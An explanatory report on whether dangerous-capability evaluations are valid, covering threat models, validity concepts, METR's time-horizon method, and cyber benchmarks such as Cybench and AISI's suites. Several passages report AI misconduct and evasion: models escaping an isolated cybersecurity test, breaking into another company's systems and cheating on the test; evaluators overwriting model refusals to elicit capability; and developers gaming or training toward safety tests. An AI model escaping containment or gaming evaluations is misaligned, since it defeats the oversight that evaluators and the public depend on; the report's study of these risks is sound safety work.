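# The validity of dangerous-capability evaluations as reference benchmarks for AI developers and safety institutes

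## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and what makes one valid

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, regardless of whether it would. Evaluators have built tests for breaking into computer networks, giving practical help with biological weapons, copying an AI system onto new machines without human help, and automating AI research. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text. Developers now connect these models to software tools so that they can take actions as well as answer questions.

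Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these evaluations before they release a model. Their written safety policies tie the results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or another set response. Safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, also run them. The first two institutes date from November 2023 and are now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed again in October 2026. An evaluation serves as a reference benchmark when several developers, institutes or forecasters use its score as a common basis for comparisons or decisions. Whether it deserves that role depends on its validity, roughly the soundness of the conclusions people draw from its scores.

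### Ability and inclination

The vocabulary comes largely from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they divided these tests into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations cover what a model can do, while alignment evaluations cover its propensity to use its abilities harmfully. The nine dangerous capabilities they list include cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, AI development and self-proliferation (spreading and sustaining copies of itself).

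The split matters because good behaviour offers limited protection. A malicious user may get around a model's refusals with prompts, and someone who steals the model may train them away. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals of its own.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of whether an AI system could act autonomously by earning money, buying computing power, installing itself on new machines and changing its approach when a plan failed. The researchers worked at ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and now the independent organisation METR. Multiple-choice exams, the usual benchmarks of the time, gave little information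 about these abilities, so the team built agents.

An agent is a model joined to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command. The scaffold runs the command on a separate computer, adds the result to the record of everything so far, and sends the updated record back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer or gets stuck.

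Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to stealing a consenting student's university login with a fake email. When a model refused, a human overseer replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, and let the model continue. In one phishing run the overseers did this ten times. Overriding refusals is sensible when testing what a model is able to do, but it would invalidate a test of what the model is inclined to do.

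Only 9 of the 48 runs fully succeeded, all of them on short tasks such as looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name, produced an unconvincing copy of the login page, and then got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site. The team concluded that these agents were far from able to sustain themselves in the wild. They also warned that the results were not an upper bound on the underlying models' capabilities, since better scaffolds or further training could produce stronger agents.

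Those agents are now a historical baseline. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the episode as a case that involved both ability and misaligned behaviour. It still distinguishes the two, because a model can help a criminal by obediently following instructions, and a model that breaks its rules may have no dangerous skill.

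### From a threat to a decision

A score from a dangerous-capability evaluation supports a decision only through a series of inferences. The series starts with a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what the AI system contributes. It then moves to the ability that matters, the tasks that represent it, the test run, the scoring, the resulting number, the decision, and finally what happens in the world.

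In an invented example, the threat a developer fears is that a small criminal group with computer skills but few experts will use the developer's model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records for ransom. The developer reasons that the group lacks the skill to move from one hijacked staff account to the server that holds the backups, so it chooses this as the ability to measure. For the tasks, its engineers build 40 simulated hospital networks, each with a secret code on the backup server. In the test run, the model gets a scaffold and two hours per network. The scoring program records a pass whenever the model submits the right code, and the model passes 22 of the 40 tasks, or 55%. Company policy sets the threshold at 60%, so the developer decides to release the model with ordinary safeguards. The developer hopes the outcome will be that hospitals are no worse off.

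Every step could be wrong. Evaluators may have picked the wrong threat, and the greater danger may be an expert gang that uses the model to attack a thousand hospitals at once. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, expect evaluators to miss some threats because an AI system's strengths need not resemble a person's. Evaluators may also pick the right threat but test the wrong ability. CSIS compares an actor's skills and resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and the test should show whether the model supplies a missing one. If the criminals can already move through networks but cannot get that first staff account, testing whether the model can move through networks measures an ability they already have.

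The tasks may be too easy if nobody defends the simulated networks, whereas a real hospital has staff who notice intruders. The test run may also understate what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw, then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers gave it a better scaffold. The scoring may be wrong if an engineer accidentally left the secret codes in a folder that any account can read, because the model could then have earned some of the 22 passes without breaking in.

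With 40 tasks, the 95% margin around 55% runs from about 40% to about 70%, so the result doesn't show whether the model is above or below a 60% threshold. Whoever chose 60% may also have had no evidence that harm begins there. It could begin at a lower rate, because an attacker who can try ten hospitals needs only one success. The outcome also depends on events after the release, since outsiders may build a better scaffold next month, or hospitals may repair the flaws that the model exploits. Shevlane and colleagues list such factors outside the AI system first among the limits of evaluation.

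These failures do not all bias results in the same direction. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not, with present methods, an upper bound. A genuine success proves that the model can do at least that much, but failing a task proves much less, because no known method shows that evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse by people. Evaluators need only do better than the attackers they worry about, and they may have real advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Whether a low score is reassuring then depends on how good those attackers are and whether the developer can keep its model from being stolen. The argument looks workable against amateurs. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that it holds against a hostile state, and they reject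 it for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human evaluator had found.

### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced similar problems long before AI researchers did, since nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, and evaluators have borrowed their terms.

| Term | Meaning | What would support it for the hospital test |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The test measures the ability that its authors claim it measures | Models fail because they cannot get through the network, and not because they garble the format of the answer |
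| Content validity | The tasks cover all the important parts of the ability | The 40 networks include the main types of hospital system and defence |
| Convergent validity | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Models rank much the same on another developer's network-intrusion test |
| Discriminant validity | Scores agree less with tests of different abilities | The ranking differs from the ranking on a test of general knowledge |
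| Predictive validity | Scores forecast later results that matter | Models with higher scores later do better in authorised attacks on real networks |
| External validity | The result holds outside the test, on real tasks and in real conditions | A model that passes 55% of simulations also gets through about 55% of comparable real networks |

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose every model does 30 points worse on real networks than in simulation, but the order of the models stays the same. The test would then rank the models correctly by how dangerous they are, but greatly overstate the danger of each one.

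Discriminant validity is easy to neglect because a test can look right and still measure something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. On one popular test of social bias, the ranking resembled the rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. A hospital test with the same defect would measure general model quality instead of the dangerous capability it was named for. Desai and colleagues also point out that agreement between tests is hard to interpret, because when two benchmarks for the same ability disagree, one may be faulty, or their developers may have meant different things by the same word.

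Reliability is different from validity. A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives nearly the same result. If the hospital test yields 22, 21 and 23 passes on three repeats, it is reliable, even if most of those passes came from reading codes in an open folder, which would make it invalid. Validity still depends on reliability, because a score that swings from 10 to 35 passes between repeats supports hardly any conclusion about the model.

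### Valid for what?

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity belongs to the claim someone draws from a score for a stated use, rather than to the test itself. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is fair evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear-algebra exercises, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because the second claim goes much further beyond what was measured. The further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs, and of different kinds. A claim about something directly measurable, such as success on other networks of the same type, needs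 good coverage and results that carry over to the new setting. A claim about an abstract ability, such as "skill at cyber-attack", also needs construct validity.

So a test can be valid for tracking a trend but invalid for declaring a model safe. Suppose the developer has run the hospital test on five successive models, with the same scaffold and time limit, and the scores have risen from 10% to 55%. The undefended networks make each score too high and the clumsy scaffold makes each score too low, but as long as those distortions stay roughly constant, the rise is good evidence that the models are getting better at this kind of work. The 55% still doesn't prove that the newest model cannot help criminals, because they may have a better scaffold.

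Denny Borsboom and other psychometricians rejected this view of validity in 2004. They argued that validity is a property of the test itself, which requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this causal account too reliant on assumptions about what exists inside a language model. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a nomological network, a map of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to observable results. Salaudeen and colleagues consider such maps vital and note that nobody has yet drawn an explicit one for AI. The practical advice for a developer deciding on a release is much the same under either account. The developer should first state the claim, then ask what evidence would connect the score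 to it.

Benchmark authors often skip that step. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest gave readers no way to tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. Just 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

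Some of the coding took judgement, and when two reviewers read the same article, their agreement was moderate. A bigger limitation is that Bean and colleagues covered only conference papers up to 2024, which leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including many dangerous-capability evaluations. Their 16.0% figure therefore describes academic practice. It is a good reason to check any dangerous-capability score for a margin of error, but it can't be used to estimate how many of those scores have one.

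Even a carefully validated test can become less valid with use. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people act to raise or lower it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, trace the law to economic policy, and later writers have split it into four variants. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that if researchers train a model to pass a safety evaluation, the result no longer indicates risk. They wrote that this can happen by accident, when test material leaks into training data, or by design, as when Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. They expected a weaker form of the problem even where nobody trains on the test, because developers will keep the training methods whose models pass and drop the others.

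## How autonomous-task suites produce a time horizon

A pass rate such as the hospital test's 55% means little outside that test's 40 tasks, and comparing it with the score on a harder test doesn't show how much more one model can do than another. METR therefore measures ability in human working time. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time skilled people need. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

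METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the model has to work through them alone over many steps. No single task is dangerous, but an AI system would need the same skills to automate AI research or to keep itself running without human help, so the time horizon serves as a dangerous-capability evaluation for autonomy. It has also become a reference benchmark well beyond METR. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's plot of horizons over time with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

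### The tasks and their human times

GPT-2, a model from 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while the models of 2025 could write complex programs. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, explains that no existing test covered this range of ability. METR therefore combined three collections of tasks. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers nearly everything from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) consists of AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, including 97 from HCAST and seven from RE-Bench.

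An easy HCAST task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A much harder one is to write a program that matches incoming payments and catches duplicates across time zones and currencies. The specification for that program is 3,000 words long, and METR's data list the task at 23 hours 37 minutes.

METR measures a task's length by paying people to complete it and timing them. METR's methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes them as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight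 hours. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people took one, two and four hours, the geometric mean would be two hours, while the ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes.

Some tasks have no usable human time, often because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. For these, a METR researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help, or METR uses the time someone took while checking that the task worked. In the 228-task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks as lacking a valid human time. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

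METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares staff's advance estimates of task length with the times people later achieved, and concludes that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 12 hours could easily take 3 hours or 48. This check only works on tasks that somebody finished, so it is weaker evidence about the tasks nobody finished, for which METR has only the estimate.

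### From runs to a curve

METR staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Automatic searches and manual checks flag runs that may contain cheating, and several people review those runs before METR settles the scores. METR says the process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

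At this point METR has a success rate for every task and a human time to go with it. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to them:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the probability is one half. The fitting program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

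A model tends to pass or fail variants of the same task together, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 variants counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a margin of error, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the published interval.

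A 50% success rate at a given task length can come from a model reliably completing some tasks of that length and reliably failing others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on one task should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. More runs on the same tasks therefore add little information, and a precise horizon requires more tasks.

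Finally, to find the trend, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the horizon's doubling time.

### A worked example

On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The curve has two parameters, so these two points determine it.

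An 80% success rate at 27 minutes means odds of four to one, and a 50% rate at 289 minutes means even odds. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore falls from 1.386 to 0 over 3.42 doublings of task length, which gives a β of about 0.41 per doubling. METR's formula also uses the natural logarithm for task length, which makes the same slope 0.58. Each doubling cuts the odds of success by a third, so they are three to two at half of 289 minutes and nine to four at a quarter of it.

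| Predicted success | Task length in human time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 7 seconds | arithmetic |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR |
| 20% | about 52 hours | arithmetic |
| 1% | about 12,500 hours, or six working years | arithmetic |

The seven-second figure for Opus 4.5 rests on the assumption that one slope holds from seconds to days, so it doesn't show that the model was unreliable on all longer tasks. The last two rows cover tasks longer than any in the suite, so no run could confirm or refute those figures.

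METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, it estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon. If a model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at tasks of any length.

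METR found a similar oddity with Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, in which strictly better results produced a lower 50% horizon. Like other models, Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so the fitting program flattens the curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

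### New tasks, a modelling error and a ceiling

By late 2025 the original suite had too few hard tasks to measure the newest models precisely. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that nobody could tell whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. This brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved its testing to Inspect, open-source software from the UK's AISI, but attributes only a small part of the change in scores to that move.

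| Model | Original suite, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Although the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error, they are lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which makes the trend line steeper. The table's estimates imply 5.7 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 on the original suite and 6.5 on the new one. Since the time between the two releases is the same, the change of suite alone makes progress look faster. METR reports that the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for all models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

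METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better and accepts a small change in what the measure captures. That seems reasonable, but it means forecasters can't simply read the difference between estimates from two suites as progress. The longer series is steadier. When METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used the new ones for later models, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

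The next revision corrected a statistical mistake. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. This lengthened the horizons of strong models, because most of their data lie at task lengths where they usually succeed, and a flatter curve through those data reaches 50% at a longer task. It shortened the horizons of weak models, whose data lie mostly at lengths where they usually fail. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

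Other choices matter at least as much for models near the top of the suite. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public changed most models' horizons only slightly, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to a little over 7. The five RE-Bench tasks, all public, account for nearly all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

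Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a time horizon estimate becomes less certain as models saturate the test, whereas scores on most tests bunch together near 100%. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, too few failures remain to limit the estimate from above, and the interval around it widens. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

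METR reached the limit of its task suite in May 2026, when it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. It reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR then added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do more than earlier models, but not of how much more, because a model with twice the ability might have received much the same score.

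METR moved to a new suite, TH2, in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended and depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

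That is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2024 and almost the same as the 109 days from the original suite. Neither comparison is strong evidence about whether progress slowed, because the tasks and models behind each figure differ.

Longer tasks solve the ceiling problem but make human completion times harder to collect. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for weeks to do it. A month before TH2 appeared, Nguyen and Fithian also warned that the relation between human time and difficulty that holds up to 30 hours may not hold for longer tasks. If a 60-hour task is barely harder for an AI system than a 30-hour one, a small gain in ability could double the horizon.

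### Objections to the human times

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives the most detailed criticism of the baselines. METR recruited the people for HCAST mainly through its employees' professional network. A total of 140 people made 563 attempts, and the original time-horizon study used 286 successful ones for 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise to all software engineers from so few people in one social circle.

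Three people can't establish how long a task takes the average engineer. METR tries to measure something narrower, the time a skilled professional who is new to the problem would take, but its numbers are noisy even for that. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. This implies that an average of three people would usually fall within a factor of 1.8. Such errors partly cancel out over a hundred tasks, but a bias shared by all the recruits would not.

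Pay could be one source of shared bias. The recruits earned $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin objects that they made more money by working slowly. However, he also describes bonuses for success and speed. For example, someone earning $80 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average would get an extra $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest to succeed. Working an extra hour would earn them $80 but might lose them the $320. Anyone with a real chance of finishing first should therefore hurry, but someone who doesn't expect to has a reason to take their time. The bonuses weaken Witkin's objection without removing it, so the listed times may be too long.

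METR's treatment of failed attempts introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose five people attempt a task, two finish in three and five hours, and three are still working when they reach the eight-hour limit. METR would list the task at just under four hours, based on the two successful attempts, although most of the group needed more than eight. METR says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but agrees that task lengths would increase if it treated long failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer. It also acknowledges that ordinary averages would raise the combined human times by about 25%, and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed.

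A contractor who has never seen a codebase needs longer than an employee who works on it every day. METR says its listed times therefore probably overstate what an expert would need in their own job, and that readers should think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. A four-hour horizon may correspond to much less than four hours of an experienced employee's work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, raise a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They praise the tasks but argue that the graph's vertical axis makes little sense. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, and answering a question can take seconds or hours depending on what the person already knows. They think someone could assemble one reasonable set of tasks on which GPT-4 scores 50% at an average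 human time of 30 seconds, and another on which it does so at 20 minutes. If so, the choice of tasks would make GPT-4's official figure of four minutes arbitrary.

Nguyen and Fithian offer the best test of this objection, because they estimate the relation between human time and difficulty from the data instead of assuming a straight line. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for the 26 AI systems, then compared that with the human times. Over the whole suite, human time predicts difficulty well, which counts against the claim that the axis means nothing. But difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller step in difficulty than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on METR's plot.

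They also calculated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, those abilities were almost identical to METR's published estimates. The plot therefore appears to track a real difference in software ability, and the conversion to hours is less reliable. Marcus and Davis are still right that a different set of tasks would produce different hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

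### Which errors change the trend

As with the hospital test, an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down on METR's logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

Most of the objections to the human times are of this kind or close to it. The clearest evidence comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. Its pseudonymous author relied on AI for nearly all of the code. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

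The size of the trend explains much of this stability. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, and METR notes that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope. Even a tenfold error in the level amounts to only 3.3 doublings. That would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by one year if it doubles every 3.6 months. A forecaster might tolerate that error, but a developer whose capability threshold was a 40-hour horizon could not, because the same error would determine whether its current model had crossed the threshold.

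An error changes the trend only if it affects newer models differently from older ones. The untimed long tasks are the most likely source of such an error, because they matter most for the newest models. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that systematically misjudging their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If such errors had doubled Opus 4.5's horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 and left the earlier models' horizons unchanged, the corrected doubling time would be about 18% longer measured from the first GPT-4, and about 71% longer measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The finding of rapid growth would still hold, but a claim that growth had recently accelerated might not.

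There is some reason to expect an error in that direction, because when estimates are noisy, the tasks with the longest listed times tend to be ones whose lengths were overestimated. METR tried to correct for this, which reduced the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The people who did the tasks may also have differed systematically from task to task. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger recruits, those tasks would look too short and recent progress too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

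Having few tasks makes short-term trends unreliable even without any bias. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, and argues that companies could game the measure because the topics were public. A reply to that post defends the trend by citing six years of data and similar exponential growth on other tests. Witkin, in a reply at Transformer, doubts that the other tests are independent evidence, since many also use guessed times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. He has a point that this makes them weaker confirmation of the trend. But shared flaws would explain the common trend only if they inflated scores progressively more for newer models. Training for the tests could have that effect, but a constant error in the human times could not.

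Critics have also argued that METR's trend understates progress. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50%, and finds a doubling time of 1.9 months instead of 6.8. The result depends heavily on why people failed. If contractors with weak incentives gave up on long tasks, their low success rate would make it easier for a model to match "human level" at those lengths, and the 1.9-month figure would partly reflect the contractors' motivation.

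None of these corrections would settle how the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four matched the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

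## What cyber-attack and self-replication tests measure

METR's tasks measure general software ability, which an AI system would need for many kinds of harm. Evaluators who worry about a particular harm need tasks modelled on it. For cyber-attacks, they mostly use isolated security puzzles and simulated networks that a model has to cross in many steps. For self-replication, they test each step separately.

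### Security puzzles

Security professionals train and compete on capture-the-flag challenges, which each hide a short piece of secret text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or server. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark of 40 such challenges from four professional-level competitions. They fall into six categories, including cryptography, web security and forensics.

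The model receives a short description of the goal, a set of files, and a computer where it can run commands through a scaffold. In some tasks it can study a copy of the target's code that contains a dummy flag, but it has to attack the running server to get the real one. A program awards 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution for every task, so a model can't fail because the task is impossible.

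Cybench rates a challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it in competition took, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Without hints, the best agents of 2024 solved no challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. These times aren't comparable with METR's, which are averages for individual professionals. A challenge that took the fastest team 11 minutes could take a typical professional much longer.

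Capturing a flag is good evidence that a model can find and exploit a weakness in a system it knows to be vulnerable. This is one step in the threat model for a cyber-attack. Capturing a flag shows little about whether the model could choose a target, move from one machine to the next, or stay hidden. Zhang and colleagues accept that most challenges test a single skill, but argue that carefully chosen ones are effective proxies for real hacking.

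The UK's AISI has a private set of 96 such puzzles, called its narrow suite, and uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these 70 by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

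### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI also uses METR's approach to convert results on the narrow suite into a time horizon, but it usually reports the horizon at the 80% success level. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months for models released since late 2024. The first rate would multiply the horizon by almost three in a year, and the second by almost six.

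Part of that difference may come from the choice of period. The eight-month trend in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, goes back to early 2023. A single speed-up in late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason step by step, could produce both figures, so the two estimates don't show that progress sped up between November and February.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) says it is unclear whether this was an isolated jump or a new, faster trend. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, even though AISI limited how much text each model could process. Without that limit, AISI couldn't calculate a horizon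 because the models failed too rarely. As with METR's older suite, the results are strong evidence that the models improved, but weak evidence of how much.

The earlier 4.7-month estimate is more robust. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons over roughly the same period. This agreement makes it less likely that the trend comes from a quirk of AISI's tasks. But the two estimates aren't fully independent, because both organisations measure difficulty by how long tasks take humans, and METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks.

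### Attacks on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers, services and weaknesses. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A run counts as complete only if the model finishes all 32 steps, but AISI also records how far each run got.

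The range covers much more of a real attack than a puzzle does, because the model has to keep track of what it has found, recover from mistakes, and use the result of one step in the next. But like the invented hospital test, it starts after the break-in, so it doesn't show whether a model could help an attacker get into the network.

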